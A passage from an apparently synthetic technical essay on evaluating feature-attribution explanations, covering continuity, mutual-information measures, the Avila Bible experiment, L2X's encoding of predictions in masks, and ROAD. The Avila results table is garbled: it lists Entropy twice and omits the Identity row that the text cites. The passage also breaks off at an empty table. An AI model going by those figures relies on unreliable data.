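The full set of counterfactuals is infinite when the features are continuous, so Leofante and Potyka select a few that lie in different directions. They compared this method with DiCE, an established program that also returns sets, by slightly changing each input and measuring how far the set moved. On diabetes data, their sets moved 0.21 on average and DiCE's moved 0.33. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the input (1.83, compared with 1.13 for theirs), and relative to that distance the two methods' sets moved about equally. On news data, their sets moved less even relative to distance. Since both methods return sets, the comparison does not measure the benefit of reporting several counterfactuals instead of one.

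### Attributions that are not advice

A defender of continuity can reply that many attributions were never meant as advice on what to do. One of Fokkema and colleagues' own examples supports this. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients score is f(x) − 1, which is about −0.98 at x = 2. Suppose a user wants a lower output and can change x by at most 1. If they read the negative sign as advice to move left, they would go the wrong way, because the function rises towards 0. But the score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, since the output is about 0.98 lower at x = 2 than at x = 0.

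Other evidence suggests that such scores are a poor source of advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a difference in output. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, these scores alone are not enough to conclude that a user will do better than random guessing at finding recourse. That conclusion would need strong assumptions about the data or how the model was trained.

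This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up one of the main arguments for continuity. If similar applicants should get similar explanations because they will act on them, then the explanations are advice and the theorem applies. Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority in that case, and that continuity is desirable only where it does not interfere with recourse. However, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) conclude in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse, as researchers currently conceive it, is not reliably beneficial.

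### Where a demand for continuity is fair

Continuity is a fair requirement for Shapley values with a fixed baseline when the model is continuous, because each value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. If the reported scores for such a model jump, the jump must come from the program that estimates them, for example from random sampling.

Integrated gradients jumps from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01) in the exam marks example. Fokkema and colleagues describe the method as always continuous, which is true of their one-feature examples but not of this one. The Shapley values also divide up the result of 1.01, and they do so without a jump. The objection to the jump is therefore stronger than it is for the gradient, but it is not decisive, because the larger mark does account for the whole rise along the straight line from zero.

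When the attribution is the gradient, it is fair to require continuity only where the model's slope is continuous. Attributions that advise people on what to do can reasonably be continuous where there is one best option, but not where people have to choose between two.

When a gradient map jumps between two nearby inputs, a tester can check whether the jump is correct by changing each feature very slightly at both inputs and measuring the effect on the output. For the two students, the effects swap along with the attribution scores, so the jump is correct. If the effects stay the same while the scores change, the explanation is wrong.

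## Feature mutual information and what it measures

Someone has to choose the features before an attribution method can score them, and monotonicity and continuity don't evaluate that choice. An explanation of a photograph can score 50,176 pixels or 50 patches, and an explanation of a refused loan can use the applicant's exact income or only her income band. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez evaluate the choice of features separately, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

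### A small example

For two quantities X and Z with a limited number of possible values, mutual information is

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))]

Here p(x, z) is the probability that x and z occur together, p(x) and p(z) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs (x, z). If X and Z are independent, p(x, z) equals p(x) times p(z), so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. With base-2 logarithms, mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

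Suppose a lender puts every applicant into one of four income bands, all equally common, and its model approves bands 3 and 4. X is the band and Y is the decision. An explanation might mention only whether the applicant is in the lowest band, and this answer is Z. Three combinations of Z and Y occur: lowest band and refused (probability ¼), higher band and refused (¼), and higher band and approved (½). The mutual information between them is

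I(Z;Y) = ¼ log₂[¼ / (¼ × ½)] + ¼ log₂[¼ / (¾ × ½)] + ½ log₂[½ / (¾ × ½)] ≈ 0.31

The decision itself contains 1 bit, so Z supplies about a third of it. Because X determines Z completely, I(X;Z) is just the entropy of Z, written H(Z), which is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). For the lowest-band question this is 0.81 bits. Other choices of Z give other pairs of values:

| What the explanation mentions (Z) | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits |
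|---|---|---|
| The exact band | 2 | 1 |
| Whether the band is 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the band number is even | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the band is the lowest | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

### Grading the features without the scores

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez divide every explanation technique into a feature extractor, which turns the raw input X into features Z = g(X), and an explanation method, which uses those features, for example by scoring them. In their analogy, the extractor supplies the alphabet and the method supplies the grammar. They evaluate the method with monotonicity and their other attribution measures, and the extractor with two numbers.

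Feature mutual information, I(X;Z), is a proxy for simplicity and broadness, and lower values are better. An extractor with a low value discards detail, which makes its features simpler, and gives many different inputs the same description, so an explanation that uses those features covers more cases. Target mutual information, I(Z;Y), is a proxy for faithfulness, and higher values are better. The formal definition takes Y to be the target values, such as class labels, but Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use the model's own predictions in their experiment. That is the right choice for measuring faithfulness to the model, because with true labels I(Z;Y) would measure what Z reveals about the world.

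The two numbers can conflict because of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a quantity cannot add information about anything else. Since Z comes from X,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The second inequality creates the trade-off. An extractor that keeps 0.3 bits about the applicants cannot keep more than 0.3 bits about the decisions. But the trade-off starts only when I(X;Z) falls to the amount of information in the decision. In the table, replacing the exact band with "3 or 4" halves the feature information without losing any information about the decision. In image classification, I(X;Z) can fall much further before the trade-off starts, because a choice among 1,000 classes contains at most 10 bits and an image contains far more.

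The extractor that reaches this limit exactly gives only whether the band is 3 or 4. This restates the lender's decision, so an explanation built on it gives no reason for a refusal beyond the refusal itself. In general, no other Z can beat the model's own output on both numbers, because that output keeps all the information about the target and nothing else.

A low value also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the features. "Even or odd" has the same I(X;Z) as "3 or 4", but it is a useless way to describe an income. Mutual information depends on how an extractor groups the inputs, not on what the groups mean. If a program shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, both numbers would stay the same, but nobody could make sense of the images.

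A high I(Z;Y) also doesn't show that the model uses Z. The earlier model reads a person's height in centimetres and ignores a second column with the height in inches. An extractor that keeps only the ignored column still has perfect target information, because the height in inches contains all the information about the output.

Most importantly for grading attributions, neither formula includes the attribution scores. Suppose two explanations of the same refusal use the same bands for income and debt, but one gives debt 0.9 and income 0.1 while the other gives the reverse. Both have the same I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), as would an explanation that gave those features random scores. The measure can therefore only compare explanations that use different features.

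### The Avila Bible experiment

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the two numbers on a dataset from the Avila Bible, a giant twelfth-century Latin manuscript. According to *The Avila data set*, a page describing the data, each row contains ten measurements of four consecutive lines of writing, and the task is to identify which of 12 copyists wrote them. The values are normalised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

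The model was a decision tree with at most five levels, which was right 60.38% of the time on test data. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept it this small so that they could read off its rules and compare them with the explanations. They picked one test row, which the tree wrongly assigned to copyist 7. Two rules lead to that answer, and the row satisfies the second, which requires:

- an intercolumnar distance above −0.10 (the row has 0.20)
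- an "exploitation" between 0.05 and 0.73 (0.41)
- a row number below 0.84 (−0.99)
- a peak number above 1.11 (2.09)

They then used LIME to explain this prediction with three extractors. Identity leaves the ten measurements unchanged. Random sets three randomly chosen measurements to −10, a value far outside the data. Entropy replaces each measurement with an interval, such as "between 0.33 and 0.71", using cut points from a shallow decision tree trained on that measurement alone. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The last column, R², shows how well LIME's linear model reproduced the tree's probability of copyist 7 near the row, where 1 is a perfect fit.

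| Extractor | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Local fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Entropy | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With Identity, LIME ranked the six measurements that appear in the two rules highest, and it correctly identified which values counted for and against copyist 7. With Random, it got some of these directions wrong and ranked the upper margin, which is in one of the rules, ninth. Yet Random had the best local fit and the highest target information.

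In the paper's printed example, one of the three altered measurements was the intercolumnar distance, which went from 0.20 to −10. Both rules for copyist 7 require it to be above −0.10, so the tree would not assign the altered row to copyist 7. LIME was in effect explaining a different row. R² cannot detect this because it only compares the linear model with the tree around whatever row LIME receives. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not say why the fit improved, but the tree may be easier to approximate in a region where neither rule applies. Even 0.39 is a poor fit, and they conclude that nobody should judge an explanation by local fit alone.

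Target information did not reveal the problem for a different reason. It is an average over the whole dataset, and on average the seven unchanged measurements were enough to predict the tree's predictions fairly well. But an explanation is about one row, and for this row Random had overwritten a measurement that mattered.

Entropy had the lowest value in every column, but its explanation was better than Random's. The same six measurements ranked in the top six, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found Entropy's evidence more in line with the tree's rules. They therefore warn that mutual information may not rise and fall with the inaccuracy of an explanation, but they still hold that lower values correspond to an inaccurate one. This is hard to reconcile with their definition. They call Identity "the best in terms of mutual information" and say that Random "performs worse", which implies that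 a high I(X;Z) is good, but by their definition Identity is the least simple of the three and Entropy the simplest.

### Where 8.80 comes from

The target information values in the table cannot all be exactly right. With Identity, Z is X, so its value of 0.49 is an estimate of I(X;Y). By the data processing inequality, no extractor's target information can exceed the true I(X;Y), but the estimate for Random is 0.51. The difference is small and can only come from estimation error.

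Both figures are probably also too low. Y is the tree's prediction, which X determines completely, so the true I(X;Y) is the entropy of the predictions. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Avila* (2018), copyist A accounts for 41% of the training rows and copyist F, the next most common, for 19%. If the test rows have the same mix, a tree that is right 60% of the time must predict a copyist other than A at least 19% of the time. The true I(X;Y) is then at least about 0.51 (in natural logarithms), and it is that low only if almost all of the other predictions go to F.

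The feature information has a more serious problem. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used a method from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, which avoids having to work out the probabilities. For each of the N rows, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two rows is the larger of their distance on X and their distance on Z. It then counts the rows that are closer than this on X alone (n_x) and on Z alone (n_z). If X and Z are closely related, rows that are close on one are usually close on the other, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high. The formula is

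I(X;Z) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_z + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is almost equal to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

Now let Z be an exact copy of X. The distances on X and on Z are then the same, so exactly k − 1 rows are closer than the k-th neighbour on either. Both n_x + 1 and n_z + 1 equal k for every row, and the formula reduces to

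ψ(N) − ψ(k)

The measurements themselves do not affect the estimate, so any continuous dataset with the same number of rows would give the same value. The true mutual information is infinite here, because an exact copy of a continuous quantity determines all its decimal places.

The UCI repository lists 20,867 rows. Training on 80% of them, a common split, would use 16,694 rows. For that number of rows and k = 3, the formula gives 9.72 − 0.92 = 8.80, the published figure. This match suggests that the 8.80 reflects the sample size and not the manuscript, but this is an inference because Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez state neither N nor k. With k = 3, the repository's own training set of 10,430 rows would give 8.33, and the full dataset would give 9.02. Kraskov and colleagues' second formula also gives 8.80 for 16,694 rows, with k = 2.

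The data are not strictly continuous. The OpenML repository lists only 48 to 751 distinct values for eight of the ten measurements, and more than 19,000 for each of the other two. If X is treated as discrete, its mutual information with itself is its entropy, which is finite. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe the Identity value as this entropy. But the formula is meant for continuous data, and it would still return ψ(N) − ψ(k), apart from the effect of tied distances.

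A similar calculation explains most of the drop to 3.70 if Random chose three measurements afresh for each row, which is unclear from the paper. A measurement of −10 is usually about 10 units from a real value, so two rows with different measurements missing are far apart. A row's nearest neighbours are therefore rows with the same three missing. Three measurements can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, leaving about 139 rows for each choice. This lowers the highest possible estimate by ln 120, from 8.80 to 4.01.

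The actual loss of information is much smaller. In 14 of every 15 rows, Random keeps at least one of the two measurements with more than 19,000 distinct values, and that value alone will often identify the row. For continuous data, the true I(X;Z) would still be infinite because Random copies seven measurements exactly.

The 0.92 for Entropy looks far too low. X determines the intervals, so the true I(X;Z) is the entropy of Z. A single measurement divided into three equally full intervals would have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and the printed example shows at least five measurements with three or more intervals each. Kraskov and colleagues derived their formula for smooth densities, but the intervals and the predicted copyists are categories. For an extractor like this one, it would be simpler to count how often each combination of intervals occurs and compute H(Z) from the counts, although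 rare combinations would still cause errors.

The three estimates rank the extractors sensibly, with Identity as the most detailed and Entropy as the simplest. But the distances between the estimates are a poor measure of how much simpler one extractor is than another.

### How much information a sample can establish

More data would help less than one might expect. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the Kraskov method approaches the true value as the sample grows. The known limit on its bias shrinks very slowly, though. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives the rate as roughly

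n^(−1/(d_X + d_Y))

where n is the number of samples and the two d's are the numbers of dimensions. If X and Z have ten measurements each, halving this limit takes 2²⁰ times as many rows, or about a million times as many.

Mutual information is hardest to estimate between strongly related variables, and feature extraction usually produces strong relationships. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, show that nearest-neighbour estimates have a ceiling that rises only with the logarithm of the sample size. In their example, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus noise of width η. As the noise shrinks, the true mutual information approaches ln(1/η) and grows without limit, while the estimate stops at its ceiling. With k = 3, the first Kraskov formula would need at least about 1.2 billion samples to return 20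 nats. Their correction, which fits a smaller, tilted box around each group of neighbours, does not have this ceiling. With 5,000 samples, its estimate kept rising at noise levels where the Kraskov estimate had levelled off.

A different estimator cannot remove the difficulty altogether. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, the bound will almost always (with a probability of at least 0.96) be no higher than

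2 ln N + 5

The reasoning is similar to that of the birthday problem. If N samples contain no repeats, we cannot tell from them whether their source has several times N² possible values or infinitely many. The smaller source has an entropy of a little more than 2 ln N, so a cautious method cannot give a higher estimate than that.

For 16,694 rows the limit is about 24 nats, well above any value in the Avila table. The limit is much more restrictive for images, because establishing that some image features keep at least 100 bits of information about the image would take about 90 trillion samples, and 100 bits is very little for a photograph. The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, which has no guarantee but gave realistic values in their tests.

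This limit affects target information less, because target information cannot exceed the entropy of the output, which is at most 2.48 nats for a classifier with 12 classes.

### When the explanation itself takes the place of Z

Dembinsky and colleagues sort evaluation measures into 41 groups, and their version of feature mutual information differs from the original. They distinguish the process of explaining from its result, which they call the explanans (for an image classifier, perhaps a heatmap). DFKI's online catalogue describes feature mutual information as the information shared by the input and the explanans, with lower values taken to mean a more compact explanans. A companion entry covers the information shared by the explanans and the model's output, with higher values taken to mean a more correct and complete explanans.

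Both entries are meant for high-level features, such as concepts or a selection of inputs, and for those the explanans is close to the original Z. For an attribution map, replacing Z with the explanans matters because the scores now enter the calculation, so attributions over the same features no longer get the same value.

However, a map that never changes gets the best possible feature mutual information. If an explanation method draws the same bright patch on every picture, the map contains no information about the input, so it scores 0. The gradient of the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ also scores 0 because it is (2, 1) for every input, but it describes the model perfectly. The score therefore doesn't show whether a constant map is a good explanation.

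Most other maps get the worst possible score. Input times gradient for the same model is (2x₁, x₂), from which the inputs can be calculated, so the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. The same is true of any continuous map that allows the input to be reconstructed. Software using the Kraskov method would return finite values for such maps, but these would depend heavily on the number of rows, as with the 8.80.

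Target information rightly gives the bright patch the worst score, 0, because a constant map carries no information about the output. But the gradient (2, 1) is also constant, so it scores 0 too, even though it correctly shows how much each input matters. Target information rewards maps from which someone could guess the prediction, which is a different property from correctness.

The easiest way to get that property is to encode the prediction in the map. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, and an explanation method colours the left half of the picture for one and the right half for the other. The map contains the full 1 bit about the output and only 1 bit about the input, the lowest value compatible with full target information, but it doesn't show why the model predicted either class.

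### Masks that encode the prediction

Real methods have learned to do something very similar. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and picks a few pixels as the explanation, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, with a limit of one pixel per image, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images.

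One pixel of a handwritten digit is far too little to recognise it from. The selector had already recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to encode it, and the predictor had learned the code. This explanation scores very well on target information. For ten equally common digits, an accuracy of 96% means that the selection keeps at least 2.05 of the 2.30 nats of information in the digit's label.

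Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the optimal solution for some methods of this kind. If the input determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and training penalises each additional selected feature, then the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input itself and encodes the result using as few selected features as possible.

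Encoding can also hide a feature that matters. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one variable, x₁₁, decides which of two formulas produces the answer. A selector can leave out x₁₁ and pick only the variables in the relevant formula, because the choice of variables already reveals the sign. L2X selected x₁₁ in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases on the three datasets, although x₁₁ mattered in every case.

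To detect the problem, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden. The positions of the remaining features reveal nothing about the class, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code. When it received only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, its accuracy was 11.4%, hardly better than guessing. They also trained a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random selections. EVAL-X classified 86.7% of digits correctly from REAL-X's selections.

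When the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% of the time with the same selections. Two radiologists ranked the four selection methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X was last with 3.57, which agrees with the EVAL-X result.

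Maps from ordinary attribution methods can also reveal the class, even though these methods do not train a selector and a predictor together. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on black-and-white masks marking the most important pixels of small photographs in ten categories. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of each photograph, compared with 85% for full images.

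This need not be a code of the L2X kind. A mask that traces a horse has the shape of a horse, and a network can recognise an outline. But it means that a high I(Z;Y) can come from the shape of the selection and not from the selected pixels. Rong and colleagues separate the two in the context of Hooker and colleagues' "remove and retrain" test. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion, then

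I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add to what is already in the altured image, and it offsets the second. If a tester paints all the deleted pixels one colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is about zero and offsets almost none of the second.

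An attribution map's shape can reveal the answer by itself, which raises or lowers the map's score depending on the test. Suppose a model must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and an accurate map marks the object. "Remove and retrain" deletes the marked object and retrains the model. The retrained model can still answer correctly from the side the hole is on, so the accurate map scores badly. The same map would score well on target information, because the position of the marked area gives away the answer.

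Rong and colleagues hide which pixels were deleted by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This made the test much more consistent. With single-colour filling, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most important pixels were deleted first was unrelated to their ranking when the least important were deleted first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two deletion orders. They call the version without retraining ROAD.

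The shape still has some influence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports an experiment that blurred attribution maps, or replaced each score with the largest one nearby, without using the model. By the data processing inequality, neither change can add information about the model to a map. Yet in most comparisons these changes lowered the accuracy after deletion under ROAD, which counts as a better explanation.

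## Where the three measures disagree

On Park's six-variable function, the gradient scored highest on monotonicity (0.99), followed by input times gradient (0.82) and integrated gradients (0.59). The local Lipschitz estimate, a measure of continuity, ranked them in the opposite order. Most of that reversal comes from the units of the scores, but some comes from a difference between the methods.

### A reversal on the test function

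The numbers in this part, apart from the monotonicity scores, are a calculation made here and do not come from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. When the attribution scores change smoothly with the input, the local Lipschitz estimate approaches a fixed value as the neighbourhood shrinks. Finding it requires the slope of every score e with respect to every input x. These slopes form a grid, the Jacobian:

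Jᵢⱼ = ∂eᵢ/∂xⱼ

A small step h in the input changes the map by about Jh. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of ‖Jh‖ to ‖h‖, which is the largest singular value of J.

For the gradient, the scores of x₀ and x₁ are both ⅔e^(x₀ + x₁). At the test point this is 1.370, and it grows at a rate of 1.370 in either input, so the Jacobian for this pair is

1.370 × [1, 1; 1, 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its largest singular value is 2 × 1.370 = 2.74. As a check, raising x₀ and x₁ by 0.01 each moves the input by 0.0141. Both scores rise by 0.0274, so the map moves by 0.0387, which is 2.74 times as far.

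Input times gradient multiplies each score by its own input, which changes the grid to 1.370 × [1.24, 0.24; 0.48, 1.48] and the constant to 2.39. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₀ and x₁ the scores x₀φ and x₁φ, where φ = ⅔(e^s − 1)/s and s = x₀ + x₁. This makes the grid [1.107, 0.131; 0.262, 1.239] and the constant 1.38. The scores of x₂ and x₃ depend only on x₂ and x₃ and change more slowly (at most 1.15, 1.01 and 0.77 for the three methods), so they do not affect the result.

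| | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Local Lipschitz constant (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.39 | 1.38 |
| The same, with inputs from 0 to 10 | 0.027 | 0.239 | 0.138 |
| Length of the map | 2.01 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Constant divided by length | 1.36 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| Constant for maps of length 1 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 1.59 |
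| Distance to a new top two (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The second row compares quantities in different units. A gradient score is an amount of output per unit of input, while the other two methods' scores are amounts of output. Suppose we measure the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The model's outputs stay the same, but the gradient's constant falls by a factor of 100 while the other two methods' constants fall by a factor of 10, so the gradient then has the best continuity.

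Dividing each constant by the length of its map gives 1.36, 2.63 and 2.08, and the gradient comes first again. This order does not depend on the scale of the inputs, as long as they all have the same scale. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues scaled every map to length 1 before comparing neighbours, which gives the same order here. This scaling helps the gradient most because its map's fastest change is mostly an increase in length. The scores of x₀ and x₁ rise together, and the proportions between the features barely change.

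Input times gradient and integrated gradients rank in opposite orders on monotonicity and continuity. Both methods give attributions in units of the output, so a difference in units doesn't explain this part of the disagreement. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path from zero to the input, which makes it less sensitive to changes in the slope at the input itself but also lowers its monotonicity.

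Continuity depends on what counts as a change in the map. Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that the usual distances between maps diverge from human perception, and they measure the stability of the top k features instead. A simple version for the test function is how far the input has to move before a different pair of features ranks highest. That distance is about 0.5 for the gradient, 0.1 for input times gradient and 0.05 for integrated gradients. This is the same order as monotonicity gives, and using the top three features does not change it. Integrated gradients does badly because its scores for x₀, x₂ and x₃ are close together (0.23, 0.30 and 0.27), so a small step can reorder them.

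Feature mutual information cannot distinguish the three methods. They score the same six raw inputs, so Z equals X for each. Replacing Z with the map does not help, because all three maps vary continuously with the inputs and have infinite mutual information with them.

### Limiting cases

Some extreme maps help show what each measure scores highly. The table assumes continuous inputs. The flat map gives every feature a score of 1 for every input. The last map uses each feature's expected error as its attribution.

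| Map | Monotonicity | Local Lipschitz constant | I(X;Z), Z = features | I(X;Z), Z = map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | Undefined | 0 (best) | Same for all five | 0 (best) |
| One random ranking for all inputs | 0 on average | 0 (best) | Same for all five | 0 (best) |
| New random scores every time | 0 on average | Infinite | Same for all five | 0 (best) |
| Copy of the input | Depends on the model; −0.64 on Park's function | 1 | Same for all five | Infinite |
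| Expected errors | 1 (best) | Depends on the model; 1.73 on Park's function | Same for all five | Usually infinite |

On each measure, some trivial method gets the best score. Using the list of expected errors as the attribution gives a monotonicity of 1, unless all the errors are equal, in which case the score is undefined. Any map that never changes gets the best continuity score. For feature mutual information, if Z means the features, the best score goes to an extractor that discards everything, for example by turning every photograph into the same grey square. If Z means the map, a map of pure noise scores as well as a constant one. The list of expected errors is the least bad of these methods because it at least comes from the model, which the others ignore.

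The two random maps differ only in when the program draws the random numbers. If it draws new scores for each explanation, the Lipschitz constant is infinite, because two maps differ by just as much however close the inputs are. If it resets its random seed before each explanation, it returns the same scores every time and the constant is 0. Resetting the seed therefore moves continuity from its worst value to its best without improving the explanations.

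A single random ranking can also score well on monotonicity by chance. With six features, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.45. These chance correlations average out over many inputs if the random scores are redrawn for each input, but they may not if one ranking is used throughout. If the model relies on the same features for every input, a ranking that scores well by chance on one will also score well on the others, so a fair comparison needs several random rankings.

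Adding target mutual information would give the constant and random maps low scores, because they contain no information about the output. But it would give the copy of the input the highest possible score, because the input determines the output. Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to attributions of a model's uncertainty and likewise concluded that no single metric is sufficient.

### Which conflicts follow from the definitions

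When a model's inputs are continuous and Z is the attribution map, the three measures can conflict whatever the explanation method. A map with a finite Lipschitz constant is either the same for all inputs or varies gradually over some range, in which case its mutual information with the input is infinite. Only a constant map can therefore have both a finite Lipschitz constant and finite mutual information. But a constant map ranks the features the same way at every input, so its monotonicity can be 1 everywhere only if the expected errors also have the same ranking everywhere. On Park's function they do not, because swapping the values of x₀ and x₁ swaps their errors. No map for that function can therefore have perfect monotonicity at every input, a finite Lipschitz constant and finite mutual information.

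An attribution map can combine any two of perfect monotonicity, continuity and finite mutual information. A constant map is continuous and has zero mutual information. A map that reports only the ranks of the expected errors has perfect monotonicity and, for six features and ignoring ties, at most log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, of mutual information, but it jumps whenever two features swap ranks. The expected errors themselves have perfect monotonicity and, on Park's function, a finite Lipschitz constant, but their mutual information is infinite.

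So monotonicity and continuity do not conflict by definition on a model like this. A map can even score almost perfectly on both and still be of little use. Suppose each attribution is 1 plus a thousandth of the feature's expected error. A person looking at the map would see six nearly equal scores, but their order is correct, so monotonicity is 1, and the Lipschitz constant at the test point is only 0.0017. Dividing that constant by the map's length gives 0.0007, which does not reveal the problem either, because the added 1 makes the map long.

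The three measures do not conflict for some models, such as f = 2x₁ + x₂ with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The gradient is (2, 1) for every input, so the attribution map's Lipschitz constant and mutual information are both 0. The expected squared error is at least ⅓ for x₁ and at most ⅓ for x₂, so x₁ never ranks below x₂. Monotonicity is therefore 1 except at the few points where the errors tie.

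Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) similarly claim in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that no explanation can maximise faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity together unless the model is linear. Robustness here is much the same as continuity, and smoothness means that similar features of one input get similar scores. The claim is right for faithfulness and robustness as they define them. But they measure complexity as the sum of the absolute scores, and this sum is lowest when every score is zero, so low complexity conflicts with faithfulness even for most linear models.

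Their main definition of faithfulness is the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient, so only the gradient itself is perfectly faithful. This definition therefore conflicts with continuity in any model whose slope changes. Suppose the gradient is 0 at one input and 0.2 at a close neighbour, as on the two sides of the tax threshold. If we minimise the sum of the squared distances from the gradient and the squared difference between the two scores, the best scores are 0.067 and 0.133. Giving more weight to continuity moves the scores closer together and further from the gradient. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem about recourse describes another conflict that arises only in some models.

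### When smoothing improves both scores

People usually face this trade-off when they decide how much to smooth a map. If SmoothGrad's noise is large compared with the distance between two neighbouring inputs, their noisy copies are nearly the same, and so their maps are similar. In the experiments of *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, while neighbours differed by about 0.1. The largest difference between neighbouring maps approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at about 200 copies.

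To find out what this costs, Yeh and colleagues define infidelity, which treats an attribution as a forecast:

E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, such as removing a patch. The product I · e(x) is the sum of each feature's change times its score, and it serves as the predicted change in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

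Smoothing helps in one example, a function with two inputs, a and b. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a tiny change in b has no effect. But if b increases while a stays at 20, the output rises one for one as b goes from 12 to 13, stays level until 14, rises again until 15, and is 18 when b reaches 15.9. The gradient predicts no change for this increase in b, which gives a squared error of 4. SmoothGrad with a very wide neighbourhood gives about (½, ½), which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

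The result is the opposite for a small change. If b rises by only 0.05, the output stays the same, as the gradient predicts, and the smoothed map is wrong by 0.025. Yeh and colleagues also prove that if the perturbation I changes one feature at a time by a vanishing amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. Whether smoothing makes a map more faithful therefore depends on how large the test's changes are.

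Averaging maps can reduce the error because their mistakes cancel. If one map predicts a change that is 1 too high and another predicts one that is 1 too low, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has none. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) prove that, for measures of squared error in general, the error of a weighted average of maps equals the weighted average of their errors minus a term that grows with the disagreement between them. This guarantees that the combined map has a lower error than its members have on average, though not necessarily a lower error than the best one.

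SmoothGrad averages maps from different inputs, so cancellation is not enough. The model must also respond to the change I in much the same way at all of those inputs. Yeh and colleagues' theorem includes both conditions:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the neighbours' maps

C₁ is small if the model's response varies little between neighbours compared with the errors of their maps. C₂ is at most 1 and is small if those errors cancel. For example, if C₁ = 0.04, the bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbours' average when C₂ is below 0.6. The printed theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound only makes sense for C₁ below 0.25, where the denominator reaches zero.

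Their experiments used 50 images from each dataset. They scaled each map to length 1 before measuring maximum sensitivity, so that shrinking a map could not improve its score. For infidelity, they rescaled each map to give the lowest possible value.

| Data and base map | Sensitivity, before and after SmoothGrad | Infidelity, before and after SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
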